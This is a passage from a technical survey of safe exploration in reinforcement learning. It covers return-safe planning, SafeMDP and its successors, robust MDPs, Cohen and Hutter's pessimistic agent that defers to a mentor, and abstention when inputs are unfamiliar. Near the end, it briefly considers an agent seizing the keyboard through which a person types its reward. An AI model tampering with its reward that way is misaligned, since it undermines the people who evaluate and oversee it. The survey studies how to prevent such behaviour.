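The definition requires a single return policy that works across the agent's whole belief, so it is not enough for each possible MDP to contain some way back. Suppose a canyon has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent does not know which is which. A way home exists in both cases, but any policy the agent can choose finds it only half the time. The definition also applies to policies rather than individual states or actions, because a step with a 1% risk may be acceptable once but not a thousand times.

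Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a maze. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not-B or C". To get home through the maze, the agent must pass through one of three doors for each clause, and a door opens only if the corresponding part of the clause is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely. A route home has some chance of working only if an assignment satisfies the whole list, so a fast way to decide whether the agent has a safe policy would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

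They get around this by solving a stricter problem. An obvious simplification would be to average the possible transition functions and plan as if the average were the truth, but this can be badly wrong. Imagine that the only way home leads through a gate that is either always open, with probability $q$, or always locked. In the averaged model every push succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the last, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get home. Its real chance is only $q$. Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model $p$ but add a negative reward for uncertainty,

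$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim b}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right],$$

and prove that the result never overstates the chance of return. For the gate, $\sigma$ is $-2q(1-q)$ per push. The value $v$ of standing at the gate then satisfies $v = q + (1-q)v - 2q(1-q)$, so $v = 2q - 1$. If the gate is open with probability 0.9, the agent plans as if it had a 0.8 chance of getting home, and so doubles its estimate of the risk.

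With this correction, the agent plans in two steps. It first computes the best return policy from every state, then finds the exploration policy expected to yield the most new information while keeping the corrected chance of return above $\delta$. It takes one action, updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home. On a grid of 50 by 100 cells, each round of planning took about 6 seconds at $\delta = 0.98$, compared with 1.6 seconds without the safety constraint.

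Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much it learned by the fall in the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of its height map. Without a safety constraint the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and the entropy fell by 3,214. With $\delta = 0.98$ it fell by 7,680, with 0.90 by 12,660 and with 0.70 by 35,975. At $\delta = 1$ the rover could not explore at all. A constraint based on the uncorrected average did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. Caution can therefore help an agent explore, by keeping it out of places where it would get stuck and learn little. The safety constraint also increased the share of the map explored in randomly generated grids.

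However, the safety level applies to each plan, not to the whole run. An agent that replans after every action may take the full permitted risk again each time. At $\delta = 0.98$, an agent that did so 35 times would have only about an even chance of getting through them all safely.

### Certifying states from a smooth safety score

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) separates the question of whether a state is dangerous from the question of whether the agent can get back from it, which Moldovan and Abbeel treat together. In this setting, the agent knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety score $g(s)$, and the agent must never enter a state whose score is below a threshold $h$.

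If scores could vary arbitrarily, the agent could learn the score of a state only by entering it. Turchetta and colleagues therefore assume that similar states have similar scores:

$$|g(s) - g(s')| \leq L\, d(s,s'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the score can change. (Similarity between states can also tell an agent when to ask a mentor for help.)

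Since measurements are noisy, the agent keeps a confidence interval for every score. It obtains these from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives each state a mean $\mu_t(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s)$ after $t$ measurements, including states the agent has never visited. The interval runs from $\mu_t(s) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s)$ to $\mu_t(s) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s)$, and the agent keeps only the part that agrees with all its earlier intervals. Call the ends of what remains $l_t(s)$ and $u_t(s)$. The algorithm, SafeMDP, begins with a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe and repeats four steps:

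1. Certify a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies $l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \geq h$.
2. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from that set in one step and get back through certified states.
3. Find the states in the safe set where a measurement as high as $u_t$ would certify something new, and choose the one with the widest interval.
4. Walk there by the shortest route inside the safe set, take a measurement and update the intervals.

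It stops when no state chosen in the third step has an interval wider than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Suppose an agent moves along a row of nine cells. A cell is safe if its score is at least 0, and the scores of neighbouring cells differ by at most 1, so $L = 1$. The agent can step left or right, except that it can jump down a ledge from cell 3 to cell 2 but cannot climb back. It starts in cell 5, which it knows to be safe. For simplicity, its measurements are exact.

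| Cell | True score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | certified, but no way back |
| 2 | 2 | certified, but no way back |
| 3 | 2.5 | in the safe set |
| 4 | 2.5 | in the safe set |
| 5 | 2 | starting cell |
| 6 | 1.4 | in the safe set |
| 7 | 0.6 | in the safe set |
| 8 | 0.3 | never certified |
| 9 | 1 | never certified |

The agent measures a score of 2 in cell 5. No cell within two steps can then have a score below 0, so cells 3 to 7 are certified as safe. The safe set grows one step at a time, with cells 4 and 6 joining before cells 3 and 7. On the right, the agent measures 0.6 in cell 7. Cell 8 could therefore have a score as low as −0.4, so the agent goes no further. On the left, the score of 2.5 in cell 3 certifies cells 1 and 2, but the agent could not climb back from them, so it stays on the ledge. It ends up with five cells, although all nine are safe.

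With noisy measurements, the safe set would grow more slowly. If the first interval for cell 5 ran from 1.6 to 2.4, the agent could certify only cells 4 and 6 until more measurements narrowed the interval. The result also depends on the designer's value of $L$. If the designer cautiously sets it to 2, the agent never certifies cell 7. With $L$ set to 0.5, the agent certifies cell 8 because the neighboring cell scores 0.6, and it would do so even if cell 8's true score were −0.4.

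Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, its safe set also contains every state that any algorithm could certify as safe from the same start if it knew the scores to within $\varepsilon$. They call this complete exploration, and the agent in the example achieved it.

The proof requires very wide intervals. It sets $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of failure, $B$ bounds the complexity of the score function and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, a failure probability of 5% would require intervals of more than 360 standard deviations on either side at the hundredth measurement. The experiment by Turchetta and colleagues doesn't test the guarantee. They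 fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations on either side. If the Gaussian process is right, a given score lies below such an interval about 8% of the time. They also certified states from the intervals directly, without the Lipschitz step, and tuned the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration.

An experiment with SafeMDP shows that the agent needs to check both that a move is safe and that it can return afterwards. A simulated rover had to map 120 by 70 metres of Mars next to a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that checked slopes but not the way back soon reached a state from which it had no safe route to its next target. A version that ignored slopes crossed the crater's edge, because its map treated every cell as reachable from every other. A version that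 always chose the most uncertain safe state, even when this could not enlarge the safe set, made no unsafe moves but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

### Learning the way back, and undoing a step

SafeMDP relies on a known map. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead have the agent learn how to get back, by training a reset policy to return it to its starting conditions alongside a forward policy that does the task. Before taking an action chosen by the forward policy, the agent checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If resetting earns 1 and failing to reset earns 0, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent abandons the action and the reset policy takes over. The region the agent may explore grows as the reset policy improves.

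In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, without lengthening training. In a simulated task of pushing a puck that could slide out of reach, the method earned the same final reward as ordinary training with half as many of these resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and also earned more reward. But the method doesn't guarantee safety. Early in training, the reset policy may misjudge which states it can recover from, and the agent then falls off the cliff. A simulated agent can be reset after the fall, but a real robot might be destroyed. The method also relies on the reset reward alone to judge whether the agent has returned. For the walking and running robots, this reward is high when the robot stands upright, so a robot that broke something and stood up again would count as having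 reset.

A rollback goes further, because the environment restores the previous state after a bad step. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combine this with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back to a state within a few steps of taking an action there, and penalise actions with a low estimate. In a standard grid task with a cliff, the combination reduced falls from 2.21 to 0.004 per episode. The rollback alone achieved the same reduction, while agents that used only the penalty fell slightly more often than ordinary learners.

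In their other task, a taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs fell from 110 per episode to 0.07, but the agent also made about 111 rollbacks per episode. It probably kept attempting illegal actions about as often as before, and the environment undid them. Actions in the real world can rarely be rolled back like this. Even the cliff in this experiment is not a trap, because falling only reduces the agent's reward and sends it back to the start.

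### Cheaper certification

More recent work keeps SafeMDP's basic design but tries to reduce its computation or relax its assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, allows transitions that involve chance. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) addresses the computation needed to update a Gaussian process, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements. It replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for each state and updates only those near the latest measurement, so the time per update doesn't grow as the agent explores.

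The agent first enlarges its safe set, using much the same certification rule and return condition as SafeMDP, and then collects reward inside it. It still needs a safe starting set, known deterministic transitions and a known Lipschitz constant. Murali and colleagues prove that it avoids all unsafe states with a probability the designer chooses, and that the value of its later policy comes within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of that of the best policy restricted to the safe region. Here $\bar\beta$ is the accuracy at which exploration stops. It must exceed $L\lambda$, because averaging over neighbours leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With the values in their experiments ($L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$), the bound on the gap is at least 16. If rewards go up to 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the guarantee is meaningful but loose.

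On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while an earlier Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe state. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier method. The larger count can't be right, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. The earlier method also ran with a rule that stops enlarging the safe set early. For both reasons, the size of the gain in coverage is unclear, though the speed advantage is well supported. CoLSAFE-MDP also needs more measurements, which could matter more than computing time if each one requires a drive across Mars.

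### How far a safe region can grow

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how much of the world an agent could ever certify in this way if it knows which states are forbidden but not exactly where its actions lead. For each state and action, the agent has a set of possible next states that is certain to include the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that avoids every forbidden state and that the agent can always stay inside, whichever possible next state occurs.

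The agent finds the largest feasible zone under its current model and tries everything in it. It then deletes from the model every transition that contradicts the new data or that would require the environment to change faster than its Lipschitz constant allows. The more precise model can permit a larger zone, which provides more data. The agent repeats both steps until neither the model nor the zone can improve further, a point Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium.

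They prove that a zone can't expand unless data from inside it rules out some transition outside it, which is possible only if the environment is in some way continuous. Even then, the equilibrium can be smaller than the largest zone that would be safe if the agent knew the environment perfectly. In three simulated control tasks, the agent found 100%, 52% and 96% of that largest zone, with no violations. Finding every transition that the Lipschitz condition rules out is NP-hard, so their program uses a simpler test, which may account for part of the shortfall.

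The first task shows how fragile the growth can be. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. The agent found the whole zone when the designers assumed a value of 1.9, but only about 1% of it when they assumed 2.0. When the agent started with exact knowledge of only a single state and action, it found 0.04%. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent can explore a reasonable area, without going below the true value. But a designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, and the agent may discover that the value is too low only by breaking a constraint.

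A feasible zone does not require the agent to be able to return. In the nine-cell example, the agent could jump off the ledge because cells 1 and 2 are safe forever. Yang and colleagues can drop the return condition because they assume that each new trial can begin in any state. For an agent with only one life, a feasible zone would prevent violations but not the loss of future reward. For example, the robot on the ridge could still descend into the valley as long as nobody had declared the valley forbidden.

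### Falling back on a trusted policy

Instead of a safe region, a designer may have a policy that is safe but not very good, perhaps one trained in a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback. Each state and action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets an exploratory policy act for as long as

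$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come} < \text{budget},$$

where the second term assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum would reach the budget, the fallback policy takes over. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. As the model improves the penalty shrinks, and the agent needs the fallback policy less often.

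Wendl and colleagues prove that, if the environment is smooth enough to learn from limited data, then with high probability every episode stays within the budget and the total regret over $N$ episodes grows more slowly than $N$. They measure regret against the best policy that respects the budget in the true environment, even if the agent could not have certified that policy at the start. They also ran the algorithm on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, it roughly doubled the reward of the fallback policy, and the measured costs stayed within the budget.

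This is the strongest practical evidence for any method in this family, but it concerns a weaker kind of safety. A budget on expected cost permits rare disasters. Ignoring discounting, if a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy can crash in one episode out of a hundred and still comply. The agent also gets a fresh start after every episode, which an agent in a trap does not. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets and handling constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states as open problems.

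### The price in terms of the theorem

The destruction theorem does not apply to these methods because they are not guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Suppose that cells 3 to 7 in the earlier example each give a reward of 0.5 per step. In one environment, cell 8 is harmless and cell 9 gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In another, cell 8 is lethal. The agent cannot tell the two apart from anything it can measure in its five cells. By the Try Everything Lemma, a strongly optimal agent that keeps returning to cell 7 must eventually enter cell 8, which kills it in the second environment. SafeMDP never enters cell 8, so it survives in the second environment but forgoes half of the available reward forever in the first.

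SafeMDP also assumes that a state's safety score never changes, which excludes environments like the one with the button. The assumption is reasonable for the slope of a hillside, but less reasonable for ice that thins in spring.

All the safety guarantees also depend on information that the agent could not have acquired safely by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel need a prior belief that reflects the real risks. SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP need a safe place to start and a correct limit on how fast danger can increase. SOOPER needs a policy that someone has already shown to be safe. If this information is wrong, the agent may enter a trap that it calculated to be safe.

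Another drawback of requiring a way back is that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Suppose Heaven or Hell had a third action that kept the agent where it was. An agent that had to be able to return would choose that action forever, even if it knew for certain which way led to Heaven. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can work with other constraints, such as a minimum on the total reward the agent expects. Under that constraint the agent could enter Heaven, but only if its prior already favoured the right action.

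## Planning for the worst plausible case and declining to act

A designer can also make an agent cautious by changing what it maximises, without restricting where it goes. The agent then turns down some gambles that look good on average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field this way, into methods that change how the agent explores and methods that replace the expected return with a more cautious criterion.

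### The worst case and the worst plausible case

The most careful criterion ranks each policy by the lowest return it could ever produce, however unlikely that return is. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this minimax criterion to learning agents. Heger's algorithm modifies Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Heger minimised costs. For an agent that maximises reward, Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, gives the update after a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ as

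$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{ Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right\}.$$

The estimate starts high and can only fall, so one bad outcome counts against an action forever, even if it happens only once in a million tries.

Robust MDPs are less extreme. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the problem that the best policy can depend heavily on the transition probabilities, which people can often estimate only roughly. The agent therefore works with a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of plausible distributions over the next state, and plans as if an opponent picked the worst one:

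$$v(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \right].$$

The opponent can choose the probabilities but not the outcome, so a rare accident stays rare.

Suppose the robot on the ridge can walk along a central path or along the edge. The central path earns 0.5 per step. The edge earns 0.6 but carries a risk $p$ per step of slipping into the valley, where every later step earns 0.2. Other robots have taken 100 steps along the edge and slipped once. The best estimate of $p$ is therefore 0.01, but the record is compatible with anything up to about 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the central path is worth 5 and the valley 2, and the value $v$ of the edge satisfies $v = 0.6 + 0.9\,[(1-p)v + 2p]$.

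| Criterion | Path | Edge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, $p = 0.01$ | 5 | 5.67 | edge |
| Worst plausible case, $p = 0.05$ | 5 | 4.76 | path |
| Worst possible case, a slip at the first step | 5 | 2.4 | path |

More data can change the robust agent's choice. If the record contained ten slips in a thousand steps, the highest plausible risk would be about 0.017, the edge would be worth at least 5.47, and the robot should use it. Under Heger's criterion, the edge's value stays at 2.4 no matter how long the record gets.

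In an earlier and shorter account, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui build the plausible set from all the distributions that make the observed transitions likely enough. They show that planning with such sets takes little more computing time than ordinary planning. The speed depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose separately for each state and action and so can exaggerate the danger. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a small example in which one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that treats the two actions separately must assume that both are certain to lead to the bad state. But no single value of $p$ makes both certain to fail, and an agent that chooses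 between them by tossing a coin has an even chance of reaching the good state whatever $p$ is.

A robust agent can also get stuck. The robot that keeps to the path never takes the other 900 steps along the edge, so its plausible set never shrinks. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the related objection that work on robust MDPs assumes the agent already knows the transition probabilities roughly everywhere, when it could have learned them only by visiting the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that pessimism as extreme as Heger's did more harm than good. Xu and Mannor acknowledge in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that even the milder robust approach can produce an overly conservative policy.

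Another criterion penalises risk without planning for the worst case. It subtracts a multiple of the variance of the return $R$ from its mean, giving $\mathbb{E}[R] - \kappa \operatorname{Var}(R)$. This penalises returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it. A gamble that pays 6 or 16 with equal chance has a mean of 11 and a variance of 25, so an agent with $\kappa = 0.25$ values it at 4.75 and prefers a certain 5, although the gamble always pays more. Optimising this criterion is NP-hard in general, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

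The exponential criterion, $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}]$, avoids the first problem. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives the same gamble a value of 7.37. It approaches the expected value as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and the worst case as $\lambda$ grows. But both criteria account only for chance under the probabilities the agent thinks it knows, so an agent that is wrongly certain a bridge will hold applies no penalty for the risk of crossing it.

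### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs neither a finite list of states nor a rough estimate of every transition. It works in general environments, and like the Bayesian agents described earlier it has a prior $w$ over a countable list of world-models, which must include the true environment $\mu$. It has a second prior over the policies its mentor might be following. At each step it does the following:

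1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds $\beta$, a number such as 0.95 that sets the degree of pessimism. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value in that set,
$$\pi^{\beta}_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}),$$
and calls this value $Y$.
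3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value $X$ of that policy in that world-model.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for instance between 0 and 2. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action recommended by $\pi^{\beta}_t$.

Suppose a robot can stay on a path worth 0.5 or cross a bridge. In world-model A, with probability 0.90, crossing is worth 0.9. In B, with probability 0.08, it is worth 0.6. In C, with probability 0.02, the bridge collapses and the reward is 0 forever. The expected value of crossing is 0.858. At $\beta = 0.95$ the set contains A and B, so crossing is worth at least 0.6 and the robot crosses. At $\beta = 0.99$ the set also contains C, where crossing is worth 0, so the robot stays on the path.

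The robot may still ask for help. If it draws A and a mentor policy that crosses, then $X = 0.9$ and $Y = 0.5$, so it defers to the mentor whenever $Z$ is below 0.4, which happens with probability 0.2. If the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to be one who crosses or one who doesn't, it defers on about 9% of steps. If the mentor crosses and the bridge holds, C is refuted and the robot crosses by itself from then on. If the mentor repeatedly declines to cross, the robot learns that this mentor does not use bridges and asks less and less often. The robot can therefore still discover a better option through the mentor's actions, unlike the Bayesian agent that stops exploring.

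Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferral goes to zero, and that the pessimistic policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's policy $\pi^m$:

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \right] \geq 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Both values start from the agent's own history, so even an agent that had fallen into a trap could satisfy this. The safety guarantee comes from a separate theorem.

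### Respecting precedent

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the robot driving into a river. A program must be able to check, quickly enough, whether a given action in a given history amounts to $E$, but the designers don't have to write that program or even think of $E$. Let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. With probability at least

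$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. Either the mentor causes it while acting for the agent, or it never happens. The bound covers the agent's whole life, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level applies to each plan separately.

The proof reverses the argument behind the destruction theorem, in which the agent presses a button because a world-model predicts paradise after the next press. In this proof, the agent refrains because a world-model predicts ruin after $E$.

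1. As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the prior.
2. The true world-model is unlikely to lose much of its probability. The chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior value is at most $1/c$. With high probability, then, $\mu_E$ also keeps more than $1-\beta$.
3. The world-models outside $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ have a total probability below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be inside.
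4. Any action that would cause $E$ therefore has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none has, then $Y = 0$ and the agent defers.

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take goes to zero, provided a program can recognise such actions quickly enough.

The last step of the proof also explains why this caution does not leave the agent permanently unable to act. Almost every situation is new in some way. For example, nobody has acted at step 1,000 before it arrives, and some world-model predicts ruin from that step on. If that model is in the agent's set, every action at step 1,000 has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then hands the step to its mentor, and an ordinary reward refutes the prediction. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive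 number, and prove that $Y$ is then 0 only finitely often. Without a mentor, the agent would have no such way to refute the prediction.

### What precedent costs in ambition

Like Mentee, the agent is not guaranteed to be optimal. It is guaranteed only to match its mentor, but Cohen and Hutter show that it can do better. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

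For more complicated environments, they argue informally that an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should act on any regularity that its evidence makes more than 99% certain. They say people fail to exploit such regularities "very often", so they expect the agent to do modestly better than a human mentor.

But the safety theorem needs far more pessimism than that. At $\beta = 0.99$ the bound guarantees nothing unless $w(\mu_E)$ is above 0.01, and an agent with many world-models will give almost none of them that much weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true environment starts with a high probability. This helps only up to a point, because the ratio of $w(\mu_E)$ to $w(\mu)$ stays fixed until $E$ happens. If describing $E$ takes 20 bits and the prior favours short descriptions, the ratio is roughly one in a million. To keep the risk of causing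 $E$ below 1%, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.99999999, even if the agent were otherwise almost sure which environment it was in. An agent this pessimistic will find few regularities certain enough to act on without its mentor. The argument for ambition and the proof of safety therefore apply to different values of $\beta$.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument, which they don't regard as settled, that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose a person types in the reward. The agent may consider two world-models, one in which the reward is whatever appears on the keyboard and one in which it is the person's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard once to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent gives that action no more value than it has under the second world-model, which is presumably very little.

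The agent is also an idealisation. Its calculations are intractable except with very simple lists of world-models, and there is no bound on how long it needs to catch up with its mentor.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor's time is expensive, and someone who deploys thousands of systems may be unable to supervise each one. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ask what an agent can learn safely if its only alternative to acting is to do nothing.

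In each of $T$ rounds, the agent observes an input $x_t$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining earns 0. Committing means following a pre-trained policy, and earns $r(x_t)$ plus some noise. This reward is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily far below 0. The inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, so the agent's choices don't affect later inputs and the model has no traps. An irreparable mistake in this model is a loss too large for the remaining rounds to make up.

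The origin stands for the situations the policy was trained on, and an input's distance $\|x\|$ from it measures how unfamiliar the input is. Liaw and Plaut assume that $r(0)$ is positive and that $r$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so similar inputs have similar rewards. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned. Its regret is the sum of $\max(0, r(x_t))$ over all rounds, minus the total expected reward of the actions it chose.

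Their first impossibility result shows why caution is necessary. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose the reward is $r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average of $\|x\|$ infinite, as in the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. An algorithm that always commits in the first round then has expected regret of at least $L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\| - 1$ from that round alone, which is infinite.

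The second result shows a limit on what caution can achieve. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin. Either committing always earns 1, or it always earns $1 - LT$, and the agent can't tell which from what it already knows. This is the same problem as Heaven or Hell, except that the agent also has a safe third option, which only limits the damage. With $T = 1000$ and $L = 1$, an agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the second. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

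Their algorithm divides the inputs by distance. If an input lies further than $\ln T$ from the origin, the agent abstains. Inside that radius it divides the space into cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and for each cube $B$ it records the number of times $k_B$ it has committed there and the average reward $\hat\mu_B$. It commits unless

$$\hat\mu_B + \gamma(k_B) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0,$$

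where $\gamma(k_B)$ is a margin for noise that shrinks as $k_B$ grows, and the last term covers the variation within a cube. Once a cube meets this condition, the agent abstains there for the rest of the run.

Inside the trusted region, this agent is optimistic and keeps committing until the evidence shows that committing is bad. A mistake there loses at most about $L \ln T$, which is about 13 for half a million rounds and $L = 1$. SafeMDP, by contrast, enters a state only once the evidence shows that it is safe.

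The expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2 + L)}{T^{1/(n+2)}} \;+\; T \cdot \Pr\left(\|x\| \geq \ln T\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and the last factor is the probability that an input is too unfamiliar for the agent to try. The first term is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward the agent may forgo outside it. Both are sublinear for any fixed distribution, but they can be close to linear. With one-dimensional inputs the first term grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, and with ten dimensions as $T^{11/12}$. The second term can also shrink slowly relative to $T$. With standard Cauchy inputs and half a million rounds, the agent abstains on nearly 5% of inputs for being too unfamiliar. To halve that share, the number of rounds would have to be squared.

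Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs, pairing each of two input distributions, a normal and a Cauchy, with each of two rewards for committing, a constant 1 and $1 - |x|$. A standard bandit algorithm did well in three of the four pairings but failed badly with Cauchy inputs and the reward $1 - |x|$. Among half a million Cauchy inputs, the most extreme is typically in the hundreds of thousands, so a single careless commitment can lose as much reward as all the other rounds could earn. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. An agent that always abstained avoided disaster, but its regret grew linearly every time. In the hardest case, it would forgo a reward of about 0.28 per round by ignoring the familiar inputs near the origin.

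In this model, the agent never tries anything outside the trusted region during a run, even if committing there would always earn 1. Liaw and Plaut call this "the price of caution", and their second impossibility result shows that it can be unavoidable. They suggest that an agent could extend the region around cubes that have proved beneficial, much as SafeMDP extends its safe set. They also note that no loss in their model is strictly irreparable, because a long enough run would make up for it, and they propose traps as a subject for further work. The algorithm needs $L$, $\sigma$ and $T$ in advance, although a standard method of restarting with longer and longer runs removes the need for $T$.

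### Learning which actions are cautious

Liaw and Plaut's model assumes that abstaining is safe. But a car on a motorway can't simply stop, and the careful response often depends on the situation. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) want an agent to work out which actions are cautious without a designer labelling any of them.

The method first trains many neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar examples. The networks start from different random settings, so their predictions match on familiar inputs but tend to differ on new ones. The agent then improves its policy in rounds. In each round it samples $N$ networks, averages the predictions of the $k$ that predict the lowest reward for its current policy, and shifts towards the actions that would have done better under that average. With $k = N$ this maximises the average prediction,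 and with $k = 1$ and a large $N$ it comes close to planning for the worst case. The method resembles Cohen and Hutter's, but it uses trained networks instead of a list of world-models and averages the worst few instead of taking the minimum.

In the first experiment the agent learned to classify 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.25 for an eleventh action, asking for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed it pictures of clothes and letters, for which no digit was correct. An agent that followed the average prediction almost never asked for help. With $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, an agent that planned for each picture separately asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. The letters it did not ask about usually looked like digits, as "o" and "s" do. When the agent had to find one policy for all the new pictures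 at once, it asked for help on at most 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters.

This caution had little downside on familiar images. All the policies classified between 96.9% and 99.4% of new digits correctly, and even the most cautious asked for help on fewer than 2%.

Other versions of the task made the cautious action harder to identify. One version had no help action, but a wrong guess of a high digit carried a larger penalty than a wrong guess of a low one, and the cautious agents shifted towards low digits. In another, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it then brought a large penalty. The cautious agents asked only when help was available and otherwise guessed low digits.

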